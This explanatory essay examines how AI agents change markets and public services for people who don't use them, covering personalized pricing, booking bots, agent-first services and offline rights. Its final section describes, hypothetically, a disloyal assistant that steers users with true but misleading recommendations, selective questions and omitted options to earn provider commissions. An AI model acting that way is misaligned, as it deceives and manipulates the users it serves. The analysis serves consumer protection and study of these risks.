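When AI makes writing easy, readers can also infer less about a writer from a carefully written text. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied proposals on a freelancing website. Before AI writing tools spread, employers favoured workers who tailored their proposals to the job, and those workers were more likely to complete it. Afterwards, employers could learn much less from a tailored proposal. In a simulation where they could learn nothing about workers' ability from written proposals, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Similarly, spending ten hours on an appeal suggests that a patient believes she is right, and an insurer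 may take appeals less seriously once anyone can produce one in a minute.

An institution that receives 600 appeals instead of ten can respond by making better initial decisions or by making appeals less likely to succeed. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example automates its reviews, which cuts the cost of handling an appeal from $100 to $1 and patients' chance of success from 50% to 10%. With 60% of patients appealing, it pays out $24,000, spends $600 on reviews and keeps $375,400, almost as much as when only 1% appealed. External reviewers could prevent this, because the insurer doesn't control how they decide, but they would need the capacity to handle far more cases than they do now.

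An insurer might also learn to predict who will appeal. In the original example, a wrong denial saves the insurer $397 on average if the patient has a 1% chance of appealing, but only $130 if she has an agent and a 90% chance of appealing. A system that searched for profitable denials could therefore concentrate them on people without agents, even if nobody designed it to. This is hypothetical, but a regulator could check for it by comparing denial rates between patients who have appealed before and similar patients who haven't.

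People who write their own appeals would also suffer if institutions responded to AI by making every appeal harder to win. Suppose a patient has a $1,000 claim and a 50% chance of success, and appealing takes $250 worth of work. She can expect to gain $250 by appealing. If her chance falls to 10%, she can expect to lose $150, so she would give up on a claim she would have pursued before anyone had an AI agent.

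## Personalized pricing and consumers without an agent

*Personalized pricing* means charging different buyers different prices for the same thing, based on data about each buyer. American regulators usually call it "surveillance pricing". A shop that can predict who will look elsewhere can offer a discount to customers who are about to leave and charge the full price to those who never check. An insurer can use similar predictions to identify claims it can deny with little risk of an appeal.

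Software can also raise a price without knowing anything about the buyer. If the tenant's rent goes up in September because many people are looking for flats, and anyone else would face the same increase, that is *dynamic pricing*. Mondaq's *Surveillance Pricing And Dynamic Pricing* explains that dynamic pricing responds to market conditions such as demand, season and time of day. If competing landlords all use a program that uses their confidential rents to recommend higher ones, that is a form of *algorithmic collusion*, which weakens competition between sellers even if every tenant pays the same. The tenant's rent is personalized if it goes up because data about her suggest that she would rather pay than move. Her landlord's agent was personalizing her rent when it estimated how large an increase she would accept.

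### Four buyers and one seller

Suppose four people want the same lamp, and the most they would pay is $10, $8, $6 and $4. The seller has no production costs and no competitors. If it has to charge everyone the same price, it earns the most at $6, where it sells three lamps for a total of $18 and the fourth person goes without. (It would earn $16 at either $8 or $4, and $10 at $10.) The buyers' *surplus*, the difference between the most they would pay and what they do pay, is $4 + $2 + $0 = $6.

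If the seller knows exactly how much each person would pay, it can charge each of them that amount. It then earns $28 and everyone gets a lamp, but the buyers' surplus is zero.

Most sellers know less than this and can only sort buyers into groups. The table shows what happens when the seller charges each group the most profitable price.

| Groups and prices | Seller earns | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|
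| Everyone at $6 | $18 | $6 |
| {8, 4} at $4 and {10, 6} at $6 | $20 | $8 |
| {10, 8} at $8 and {6, 4} at $4 | $24 | $4 |
| {10, 4} at $10 and {8, 6} at $6 | $22 | $2 |
| Each buyer at their own maximum | $28 | $0 |

Sorting can therefore help or harm buyers, depending on how they are grouped. The person who would pay $8 can get the lamp for $4 if the seller groups her with someone who would pay only $4, because the seller earns the same from that group at either price. If the seller charged the group $8 instead, it would still earn $20 in total, but the buyers' surplus would fall from $8 to $4. A seller that can choose the groups also has no reason to choose these, since it earns more by putting similar buyers together.

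Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out everything that sorting could do when a single seller offers one product. Any division of the gains is possible if it meets three conditions:

1. Buyers' surplus is at least zero.
2. The seller earns at least as much as with its best uniform price.
3. The two amounts add up to no more than the product is worth to all the buyers.

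In the lamp example, the seller has to earn at least $18 and the total can't exceed $28, so buyers could end up with anything from $0 to $10.

Reaching $10 requires splitting up people with the same valuation. Suppose there are 300 people of each kind. One group contains all 300 of the $4 buyers and 200 of each other kind. The seller earns $3,600 from this group at either $4 or $6, and less at $8 or $10, so it is willing to charge $4. It charges the remaining 300 people $6 and earns $1,800. Its total is $5,400, the same as if it charged everyone $6, but the buyers' surplus rises from $1,800 to $3,000, or $10 for every set of four.

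Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company that holds the data might form such groups to benefit consumers, perhaps under pressure from regulators. Even then, a buyer who would pay $10 has a one-in-three chance of being placed in the $6 group, so she would still gain by passing as a $4 buyer.

Later work has qualified the result. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on ‘The Limits of Price Discrimination’*, found counterexamples to a supporting claim about random prices and proposed a new definition to repair the claim. According to Haghpanah and Siegel (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination*, the best outcome for buyers can always be achieved only if the seller's best choice in every market is to offer just its top product. A shop that also profits from selling a cheaper model may not meet that condition.

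### An experiment with real prices

The most detailed field evidence comes from business customers. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports a pricing experiment at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay a monthly fee to find job applicants. In September 2015, the company showed 7,867 prospective customers each one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399. At $199, about twice the normal price of $99, it made only about a quarter fewer sales than at $99.

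Dubé and Misra used these results to estimate how different firms respond to price, based on what the firms had entered when they registered, such as their location and the benefits they offered employees. The most profitable uniform price was $327, while the most profitable personalized prices ranged from $126 to $6,292. Compared with charging everyone $327, personalization would raise revenue by 19% and reduce customers' total surplus by 25%, even though 63% of them would pay less. ZipRecruiter was unwilling to charge anyone more than $499. With that limit, revenue rose by 8% and surplus fell by 2%.

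Dubé and Misra then tested the prices on new customers. ZipRecruiter earned an average of $22.57 per prospective customer at a price of $99, $37.79 at $249, and $41.59 with personalized prices capped at $499. The gap between the last two figures is not quite statistically significant, but it matches what the model predicted.

The finding that most customers would pay less depends on comparing personalized prices with $327, a price ZipRecruiter never charged. After the first experiment, it raised its price for everyone to $249. The median personalized price was $277, so most customers would have paid more than $249 under personalization. Customers' total surplus would also have been about 11% lower than at $249, even with the cap.

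Campaigners sometimes exaggerate how much customer data contributed. *Governor Hochul*, a Bronx Times opinion piece by sponsors of a New York bill to ban surveillance pricing, attributes an 84% rise in profits to ZipRecruiter's use of customer data. Raising the price to $249 for everyone had already increased revenue per prospective customer by 67%, and personalization raised that higher figure by about 10%.

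The firms that got lower prices were typically smaller, with about 10 employees rather than 20. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, similarly expects personalized pricing to work mostly as a discount for price-sensitive households, which are often poorer. A ride-hailing study that simulated personalized prices found that 62.5% of riders would be better off, but riders' total surplus would fall by 2–3%, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*. The riders who lost were those willing to pay more for a shorter wait. They may include wealthy riders as well as people with urgent trips, such as a nurse who is late for her shift.

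### How common the practice is

Nobody outside the companies knows how often shops personalize prices. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) examined documents from six companies that supply pricing and marketing tools, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The six had at least 250 clients in total, among them grocers, clothing shops and online casinos. Several claimed that their tools increased clients' revenue by 2–5%, and some claimed that they increased profit margins by 1–4%.

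The tools can draw on a person's location, past purchases and mouse movements. But most of the FTC's examples of how a shop might use them are hypothetical, and some of the suppliers denied that their tools set individual prices. Staff had reached no firm conclusion about how the tools affect what people pay. Two of the five commissioners objected to publication. In his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) complained that the outgoing majority had rushed out summaries based on a couple of months of documents.

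A test of the grocery delivery service Instacart produced clearer numbers on the separate practice of offering shoppers different prices for the same item at the same time. In September 2025, researchers had 437 volunteers in four US cities simultaneously put the same items from the same store into their online carts, without buying them. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 74% of the items appeared at more than one price, and some at five. The gap between the highest and lowest price averaged 13% per item and reached 23%, according to a letter from House Oversight Democrats. One box of crackers in Seattle was priced at $3.99 for some shoppers and $4.89 for others.

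Instacart said these prices came from randomised tests and called the differences "negligible", according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026). The volunteers' results can't rule out random pricing, because people would see different prices whether the prices were random or personalized. If the prices were random, a family would get high prices on some items and low prices on others. The researchers' widely repeated estimate that the differences could cost a household up to $1,200 a year would then apply only to a family that kept getting the high prices.

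Random price tests still matter because sellers use them to learn how to personalize prices. ZipRecruiter's first experiment was such a test, and only the later analysis linked firms' characteristics to what they would pay. On 22 December 2025, Instacart ended all such tests on its platform, admitting that they had led some customers to question its prices. According to Quartz, it also promised that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would see the same prices.

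### What a shopper's agent could do

An agent can compare far more shops than a person can. If a buyer would pay $10 for a lamp but her agent finds it elsewhere for $5, she no longer has to pay more than $5, whatever the seller knows about her. An agent can also bargain, as the agents in Project Deal did, or wait for a discount. In one of the FTC's examples, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they would buy anyway, and sends discount codes to occasional customers who might stop buying there. An agent could hold off on routine purchases until a code arrived. A loyal customer without an agent would pay full price and probably never hear about the promotion.

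Agents could also conceal how much their users would pay. Dubé and Misra point out that personalized pricing is profitable only if customers don't disguise themselves, and give three reasons why ZipRecruiter's customers probably wouldn't. A firm had to register to see a price, so few would discover that prices differed. The formula used 133 variables, too many for anyone to guess which answers led to a low price. And false answers would bring in less suitable job applicants. An agent that could register repeatedly with different details would weaken the first two reasons, though not the third. It would also have to keep its user's budget secret, which some of the buying agents Zhu and colleagues tested failed to do.

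Concealing one's willingness to pay works only while few buyers do it. Suppose a seller offers a lamp for $4 to 100 people who would pay no more than that, and AI agents help some buyers who would pay $10 pass as members of this group. With 66 impostors, the seller still earns slightly more from the group at $4 (166 × $4 = $664) than at $10 (66 × $10 = $660). With 67, the seller earns more at $10 and raises the price, which prices out the 100 people the discount was meant for.

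Buyers without agents could become the group from which sellers earn the most, even if no seller deliberately targets them. A pricing system identifies people who buy promptly, rarely compare prices and seldom abandon a cart, because they have tended to accept higher prices. As other shoppers use agents to compare prices and delay purchases, people without agents will make up more of this group. Their data will also be easier to interpret, since nobody is disguising it. If they are poorer on average than people with good agents, personalized pricing could charge the poor more, the opposite of what CCIA expects.

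### When active shoppers protect everyone else

The main counter-argument is that a shop that charges everyone the same price has to satisfy its most careful customers, so people who never compare prices benefit from those who do.

Suppose 100 people would each pay $10 for a lamp. Sixty have agents that can find it elsewhere for $5, and the other 40 never look. At $5, the shop sells to everyone and earns $500. At $10, it sells only to the 40 and earns $400. It therefore charges $5, and the 40 people without agents save $5 each because of shoppers they have never met. If costs are zero, the shop prefers the low price when

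share of buyers with agents > 1 − (low price ÷ high price),

which here means more than half. If the agents could find the lamp elsewhere only for $9, it would take just over 10% of buyers to bring the price down, but everyone would save only $1.

This protection fails if too few people have agents. If 30 people have them instead of 60, the shop earns $700 by charging $10 and $500 by charging $5, so it charges $10 and gives up sales to the careful shoppers. Early adopters may therefore not protect other shoppers until enough people have agents.

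It also fails if the shop can tell the two kinds of buyer apart. The shop then charges the 60 people with agents $5 and the other 40 $10, and earns $700. It could do this through personalized pricing, or through a separate, cheaper website that only agents bothered to use.

Third, it can fail if agents take their users' business elsewhere. If the 60 always buy from an online warehouse, the shop is left with customers who don't compare prices, and it has no reason to keep its price at $5. This seems most likely for small local shops and for automatic renewals, where the customers who stay are the ones who never checked. Finally, agents need a cheaper seller to send their users to. If there is only one seller, they have nothing to compare, though they can still wait or bargain.

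The ride-hailing research also suggests that more competition would help, because it attributes most of the harm riders and drivers suffer to the platforms' market power rather than to personal data. Competition would give agents better alternatives to find, but it would do less for people who don't look for them.

### Disclosure rules and bans

Since 10 November 2025, New York State has required businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A federal judge dismissed the National Retail Federation's free-speech challenge to the requirement, according to SlashGear's *New York Cracks Down On Companies Using Your Data For Personalized Pricing*. The notice doesn't have to state what other people pay, or whether the data raised or lowered the price. It tells a shopper only that she may have a reason to check other shops, which she must do herself if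 she has no agent to do it for her.

Several states and cities have gone further. The table draws on Mondaq's account, National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026).

| Place | Date | What the law bans |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Signed 23 July 2026 | Surveillance pricing of groceries |
| Maryland | In force since 1 October 2026 | Using personal data to charge a particular customer more for untaxed food, at large food shops and delivery services |
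| Connecticut | In force from 1 July 2027 | Surveillance pricing by retailers and delivery services; most other online sellers must disclose it |
| New York City | Passed by the council on 12 November 2026; in force a year after becoming law | Surveillance pricing of goods and services generally |

According to Wilkins's *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*, Seattle became the first US city to act against surveillance pricing in September 2026. New York State's legislature passed a similar statewide ban in June, but the governor had still not signed it in late November. The Federal Trade Commission took a first step towards disclosure rules in April.

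The laws also differ in who can enforce them. New Jersey lets customers sue, while in Maryland only the state can act, and it must first give a business 45 days to correct a violation. New York City's law would let customers ask what personal data went into a price and how the business used it. An agent could send such requests routinely, but few people would write one by hand for a small purchase.

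A ban protects people without agents better than a notice does, because they don't have to do anything. It also restores the conditions under which careful shoppers protect everyone else. But some people lose from it. In the lamp example, the person who would pay $4 goes without a lamp if the price returns to a uniform $6. Restricting only some data can also hurt customers. Dubé and Misra found several cases in which letting ZipRecruiter use fewer kinds of customer data would have left customers with less surplus than letting it use all of them.

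Most of the laws exempt discounts, because lawmakers don't want to abolish loyalty cards or reduced prices for pensioners. A shop can therefore get around a ban by raising its list price to $10 and offering a personalized $5 discount to customers who seem likely to leave. New York City's law is meant to prevent this by allowing only certain kinds of discount and forbidding shops to combine purchase history with other data such as browsing. Maryland's law is narrower because legislators removed wording that would have covered prices set for a group of consumers, so a shop there might be able to charge more to everyone it classes as unlikely to compare prices.

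Shops can also separate customers who have agents from those who don't without using personal data. Suppose a shop charges $10 and publishes a $5 coupon that anyone may use but that takes twenty minutes to find. Agents will find it for their users, and most other people will pay $10. A ban on using personal data to set prices would not apply to this coupon.

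## People who do not delegate to AI agents

Some of the shoppers who never find the $5 coupon want an agent but don't have one. Others could have one for free but don't want it. Some people enjoy haggling, while others may distrust AI, object to it on religious or environmental grounds, or not want a company to see their bank statements.

*Choose Your Agent* gives some idea of how many people refuse AI help even when it is free. Its participants bargained in groups of three, and all of them could use AI. When they could hand a whole move over to the AI, 35% never let it make an offer. When asked which kind of help they would want in another game, 21% chose none, while the largest group, 44%, chose AI that only suggested moves. People who wanted no help often mentioned trust and control. They had also been the least confident about playing well, so they probably refused because they doubted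 the AI rather than because they trusted their own skill.

Not delegating didn't seem to hurt players in the bargaining game. Those who never delegated an offer scored 0.218 on the game's scale, compared with 0.201 for those who did and 0.179 for people in earlier games without AI. The improvement over the earlier games could be due to chance, and better bargainers may have been more likely to play without delegating.

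The game's rules also protected players who didn't use AI. Every player got the same number of turns, used the same website and couldn't see who else was using AI. Outside the game, agents can fill the queues that everyone uses (*congestion*), businesses can rebuild their services around agents (*redesign*), and people can draw conclusions about anyone without an agent (*inference*).

### Congestion

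Simple bots caused congestion long before AI agents existed. New York's attorney general reported in 2016 that a ticket broker's bot had bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert within a minute. Congress banned such bots that December, but federal regulators did not bring their first cases under the law until 2021.

Resellers used bots to grab driving test slots in Britain, and the National Audit Office found that learners were paying up to £500 for one, as reported in The Independent's *What learner drivers need to know about changes to driving test booking* (2026). The official price is £62 on weekdays and £75 at other times, according to the government's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services*. By May 2026, the average wait was more than 22 weeks. Bots don't create extra tests, so a learner who buys an early slot makes somebody else wait longer.

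The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the tests, changed the booking rules that spring. Learners can now change a booking only twice, according to *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026* (2025). DVSA's *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service* (2026) added that from 12 May only learners could book their tests, and that from 9 June they could move a test only to a nearby centre. In late August, DVSA's *Listening learning changing my first update to driving instructors* (2026) reported that the share of appointments still open for booking had risen from 7.7% to 11.8%. The new rules may not explain all of this rise, because examiners also carried out 15% more tests in July than a year earlier. DVSA admitted that waits were still too long.

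The rules also stop driving instructors from booking tests for their pupils, so some pupils have lost a human helper because of other people's bots. DVSA had a reason to exclude instructors, since touts were offering them up to £250 a month for the use of their access to the system, according to STV News' *New driving test booking rules come into force*.

Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be free to send an agent, and that a service should restrict agents only as much as needed to prevent a concrete harm. Allocating slots by random draw might meet that standard. Suppose 1,000 learners want 100 slots, and 300 of them have bots. If the slots go to whoever clicks first, the bots take all 100. If each learner can enter a draw once during the week, the 700 without bots can expect 70 slots, because speed no longer helps. The agency would have to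 check identities to stop bots from entering more than once.

AI-written job applications cause congestion without breaking any rules. A recruiter with time to read 100 applications can read them all if she receives 100, but if she receives 1,000 and picks at random, an applicant who spent a whole evening on his application has a one-in-ten chance of having it read. The flood of applications on LinkedIn pushed employers towards automated screening, which may be no better for that applicant.

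Public consultations also depend on how much officials can read. In 2017, the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including over 7.7 million from one college student. These fakes did not require advanced AI, but AI can word each one differently, which makes them harder to filter out. Sharp and colleagues project that well-funded groups could use many agents to overwhelm consultations.

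Volunteers have even less spare capacity. In March 2026, an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia articles. Human reviewers soon noticed and banned it, but Pattison and colleagues concede that hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the reviewers, and accept that some online spaces may keep agents out for this reason.

Agents and people don't always compete for the same things. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a route-choice experiment in which agents and people reacted to the same warning in opposite ways. Agents that behave like this would leave the emptier road to people. But there is little reason to expect them to leave people a scarce driving test slot or a cheap flat.

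### The advantage of answering first

People can lose business by being slow even when there is no shortage of slots. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. AI agents acting for customers looked for restaurants or contractors, and other agents answered for the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer's agent had to find the business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. It could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

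The customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. In many cases, they chose later offers less than 7% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smallest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, when it chose the first offer 4.5 times as often as the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time, without waiting to compare it with another.

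Every business in this market had an agent, so applying the results to slower human sellers is an extrapolation. Suppose three equally good plumbers compete for 100 jobs. Two have agents that reply within seconds, and the third answers her own messages at lunchtime, so her offer arrives last. If customers' agents choose the last offer 5% of the time, she gets five jobs instead of the roughly 33 she would get from an even split.

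She might be able to make up for this by charging less, and studies of how list order affects agents' choices give her some reason for hope. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), shopping agents chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, but for price-sensitive models the first position was worth at most 3.2% of the price. Kireyev (2026) tested 28 models on hotel bookings in *PriceBench*, and only five, mostly small or weak ones, nearly always picked the first hotel whatever its price and quality. Models also differ in which position they favour. Given two neutral descriptions of software tools in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models from OpenAI and DeepSeek picked the first 80% to 97% of the time, while Claude picked it only 21% of the time.

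An agent reading a list can see all the offers at once. If a customer's agent has already paid one plumber by lunchtime, a plumber who replies later cannot win the job by offering a discount.

This haste hurts customers too, because their agents miss better offers that arrive later, so developers have a reason to make agents wait. The tests also used models from 2025 or earlier. Waiting until the evening would do little harm to a customer who wanted a new kitchen, but a lot to one with a burst pipe.

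The same simulations suggest that some people are right to do their own shopping. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, but by only 4% with GPT-4o. It is less clear how people fare in markets they share with agents. The position paper *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) treats as an open question whether such markets serve the people in them. A protective effect in its simulations failed to replicate, and the paper reports no tests with real people.

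### Services built around agents

Services that only agents can use are still rare. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, is for AI agents, and people are only supposed to watch. But people do not need it for necessities such as housing. More often, a service still lets people use it without an agent but allows that option to get worse.

In-person services can decline without any hostility towards the people who use them. Suppose an office counter costs $200,000 a year to run and gets 20,000 visits, so each visit costs $10. If nine-tenths of the visitors switch to AI agents, each remaining visit costs $100. The office shortens its opening hours to save money, which drives away more visitors and makes the next cut easier to justify. Something similar happened in British banking as customers moved online. Banks and building societies have closed more than 6,000 branches since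 2015, according to the consumer group Which?, so people who never wanted online banking now have to travel further.

Agents could also make ordinary websites less useful to people who browse for themselves. Bansal and colleagues note that a business may not list every version of its products online. An agent can ask about the others with almost no effort, while a person would have to phone. A shop whose customers mostly send agents would have less reason to keep its website complete or to answer the phone. Sharp and colleagues raise a similar concern that citizens without agents could be at a disadvantage if officials design all public services for agents.

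Businesses can serve both customers who use AI agents and customers who don't. Bansal and colleagues note that people could follow the same steps their agents used to search, negotiate and pay. A shop could put a readable web page on top of the system that serves agents, which would probably cost far less than keeping a counter open.

### Conclusions about people who refuse

People may think better of someone who doesn't use an agent. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than players labelled as human when both were in the same group (£0.725 against £0.879). This happened even when the experiment described the AI as acting for a person. Players labelled as human also earned more in these mixed groups than in all-human groups (£0.805). The human advantage was nearly twice as large in majority-human groups as in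 majority-AI groups, so it may shrink as agents become common.

When agents make it very easy for people to prove something good about themselves, refusing to do so can count against them. The legal scholar Scott Peppet described this process in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). Suppose five tenants will cost their landlord $0, $100, $200, $300 and $400 a year in damage and late payments. He can't tell them apart, so he adds the average, $200, to everyone's yearly rent. Then agents let tenants send verified payment records in a second. The $0 and $100 tenants send theirs and get a lower rent. The other three cost $300 on average, so the $200 tenant now gains by sending hers, and then the $300 tenant does too. The landlord concludes that anyone who still sends nothing must be a $400 tenant, so he adds $400 even to the rent of a tenant who would cost him nothing but keeps her records private on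 principle.

She does better if many other people refuse on principle. Suppose there are two tenants of each kind, and one of each pair never shares records. The five who refuse on principle and the two costliest of the others then share no records. These seven cost the landlord $243 on average, so that is what she pays. A law could protect her further by banning landlords from using such records, but then the careful tenants who were happy to share them would go back to paying $200.

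There is little direct evidence that landlords or employers already penalize people for not using an AI agent. To do so, they would have to know who doesn't use one, and a landlord may not be able to tell a good letter that a tenant wrote herself from one written by an agent.

### Rights to an offline route

Governments faced a similar problem when they moved their services online. In a 2018 survey by the British government, only 54% of people claiming Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, could register their claim online without help. Many of the others needed a person to help them use the website, which is a different remedy from offering a paper form.

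British businesses also had to file their sales tax returns online. In 2013, a tax tribunal ruled in favour of several traders who couldn't because of age, disability or poor internet access. It held that the rules breached their human rights by making no exception for them, and the government then added one. In another case that year, two Seventh-day Adventist beekeepers who avoided computers for religious reasons won the right to file on paper, though someone who merely distrusted computers would probably have lost.

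In 2022, France's highest administrative court ruled that the state could require foreigners to apply online for residence permits, but only if it helped those who had difficulty and offered another route to those who still couldn't apply. Denmark made digital post from the authorities compulsory in 2014 and let people apply for an exemption on grounds such as disability or having no computer at home. These protections mostly help people who can't use a system. They also require people to know about the exemption and often to explain their circumstances to an official.

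Laws that require businesses to accept cash can protect people whatever their reasons for using it. Since November 2020, New York City has barred most shops and restaurants from refusing cash or charging more to people who use it. About 4% of US households had no bank account in 2023, according to a federal survey, and the rate was more than five times as high among Black households as among white ones. Some couldn't afford a minimum balance, while others distrusted banks or wanted privacy. New York's law covers customers in all these groups, as well as those who have a bank account but prefer cash.

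A right that covers only part of a service is worth much less than one that covers all of it. Since 2024, Britain has required large banks to keep reasonable access to cash, but shops may still refuse to take it, so a person can withdraw £20 and find nowhere nearby to spend it. A right to avoid AI agents could fail in the same way if a landlord had to publish a phone number but didn't have to answer it.

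### Whether a costly refusal is free

Suppose a tenant has to wait three hours to reach her landlord herself, while an AI agent would get through at once. She can still refuse to use an agent, but it's less clear that she is free to do so.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a choice can be voluntary even when other people's actions leave only poor options, as long as those people acted within their rights. His example was a man who can marry only one woman or stay single because everybody else has already paired off. On this view, nobody has a right to the old terms of trade. People who dislike AI agents have no claim on shops that used to employ clerks, just as coach drivers had no claim on passengers who preferred trains.

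Serena Olsaretti objected in *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) that a person does not act voluntarily if she acts *because* she has no acceptable alternative. On this view, a woman who hands her bank records to an agent only because she would otherwise wait months for housing benefit does not do so voluntarily, even if every official followed the rules. Her choice would be voluntary, despite the same wait, if she would have used the agent anyway.

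Nozick's argument is convincing for an ordinary purchase such as a lamp. If one shop dismisses its clerks, a customer can try another, and if serving her in person costs a shop $6 more, it can fairly charge her the $6. A charge of $40 would be harder to defend, because most of it would be a penalty for refusing to use an agent. The argument doesn't excuse bots that break booking rules, since their owners had no right to the slots. A learner driver who complains about these bots is asking for the official price and her place in the queue, not for the old terms of trade.

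The argument is also weak where the state requires people to use a service. A citizen must file a tax return and can't choose another tax authority. It's hard to see why she should pay more or wait longer because she won't let an AI system read her accounts. She has a good claim to a way to file that works without an agent, though not necessarily to one that is as fast.

Other taxpayers can reasonably object to spending $100 on each of her visits. But if ten agencies that each get 2,000 visits a year shared one counter, the cost would fall back to $10 a visit. France does something like this at more than 2,000 "France services" offices, where staff help people with taxes, pensions, health insurance and services from several other agencies.

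## Assistants whose loyalty lies with the provider

People who use an AI assistant can still have nobody representing their interests, as when a tenant's "renewal helper" works for the letting platform. The same conflict of interest can affect far more people when the company behind a popular assistant also earns money from the businesses its users deal with.

### What loyalty means

An assistant is *loyal* to its user if it acts in her interests when they conflict with those of its provider, the company that runs it. When the user's and provider's interests agree, loyal and disloyal assistants behave the same way, so translating a letter well, for example, is not evidence of loyalty.

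An assistant can be accurate, helpful and obedient without being loyal to its user. It can mislead the user with true statements. There are often several ways to satisfy a request, and the assistant may choose the one that earns the provider more. Even if it follows every instruction from the user, she can't give instructions about options she has never heard of. The provider also gives instructions, and an assistant that follows them without telling the user can have perfect intent alignment with the provider.

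Suppose the tenant asks for a quiet vacuum cleaner under $200. Model A costs $120, produces 68 decibels and has a five-year guarantee. Model B costs $180, produces 67 decibels and has a two-year guarantee, and its maker pays the assistant's provider a 10% commission. Every other model under $200 is louder.

An assistant loyal to the buyer recommends machine A and adds that B is one decibel quieter, a difference she would barely hear, but costs $60 more and has a shorter guarantee. A disloyal assistant recommends B as the quietest model within her budget, mentions the two-year guarantee and offers to order it. Everything in both answers is true and both machines meet her request, but the disloyal answer costs her an extra $60 and earns the provider $18.

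One way to test loyalty is to keep the user and the products the same and change only who pays the provider:

sponsor effect = chance of recommending a product when its seller pays − chance when its seller does not.

An assistant loyal to its user has a sponsor effect of zero, meaning that outside payments don't change its answers. The same is true of an assistant that always favours its provider's own products, so measuring the sponsor effect doesn't detect this bias. A tester could catch some of these cases by asking for advice that would cost the provider money, such as how to cancel a subscription or whether a rival's free service would be good enough.

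### Steering without false statements

A provider can also profit from what its assistant leaves out. If A's maker has no deal with the provider, the assistant might leave A out of the five vacuum cleaners it shows the tenant. Or it might recommend A but place the order with a partner shop that charges $10 more than the shop down the road. She gets a good vacuum cleaner either way, so she has little reason to look further.

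In *selective elicitation*, an assistant steers a user through its choice of questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this with simulated shopping agents. If the assistant asks the tenant how much noise bothers her but never asks how long she wants the machine to last, B will seem the better choice, and she may even feel that the assistant listened carefully.

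Some conflicts concern the user's data and her freedom to leave. The provider may learn from her conversations with the assistant that she could afford $200, which is valuable to anyone selling her something. After a year, the assistant has information about her flat, budget and habits. She would have to provide all this again to a rival assistant, so she may stay with her current one even if she suspects it of favouring sponsors.

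Ordinary tests of AI quality would miss most of this. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing models to include advertising in their answers lowered their scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

### Advertising in assistants at the end of 2026

Among companies that publish detailed rules for their chatbots, OpenAI has the largest chatbot advertising business. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) argued that advertising would let more people use the company's models without paying. The company began testing ads in the US that February. By October, ads had reached 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands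 to 26 new countries*.

Only people on the Free and $8 Go plans see these ads. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads don't influence answers, and OpenAI labels them and keeps them separate. Advertisers can't see conversations and get only aggregate figures such as the number of clicks. During the test, OpenAI kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics, and from users it believed to be under 18. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

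These rules deal with the most obvious kind of disloyalty, a paid recommendation inside an answer, but they still let OpenAI make money from what users reveal. OpenAI tells advertisers that it selects ads partly by the "context and intent" of the current conversation. Users who turn personalization off still get ads based on that conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) also announced tools that aim ads at chosen audiences and optimise them for results such as sales.

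OpenAI has added new forms of advertising since February. In September, it began testing agents sponsored by businesses, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). In November, ChatGPT began showing ads while users waited for an image, as Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports. One user saw an ad for dog food after a conversation unrelated to dogs.

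OpenAI's purchasing assistant, "dots", suggests purchases without waiting for a request. OpenAI made it available on the ad-free $20 plan in December. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* reports that the company doesn't use information from a user's dot to target ads, but hasn't ruled out putting ads in the assistant later. A spokesperson said a dot may consider price, availability and reviews, among other things, but didn't disclose how much weight each gets. A dot can pay only on supported sites, which may favour those shops even if none of them buys an ad. The user still has to approve each purchase, but that doesn't show her the alternatives the dot left out.

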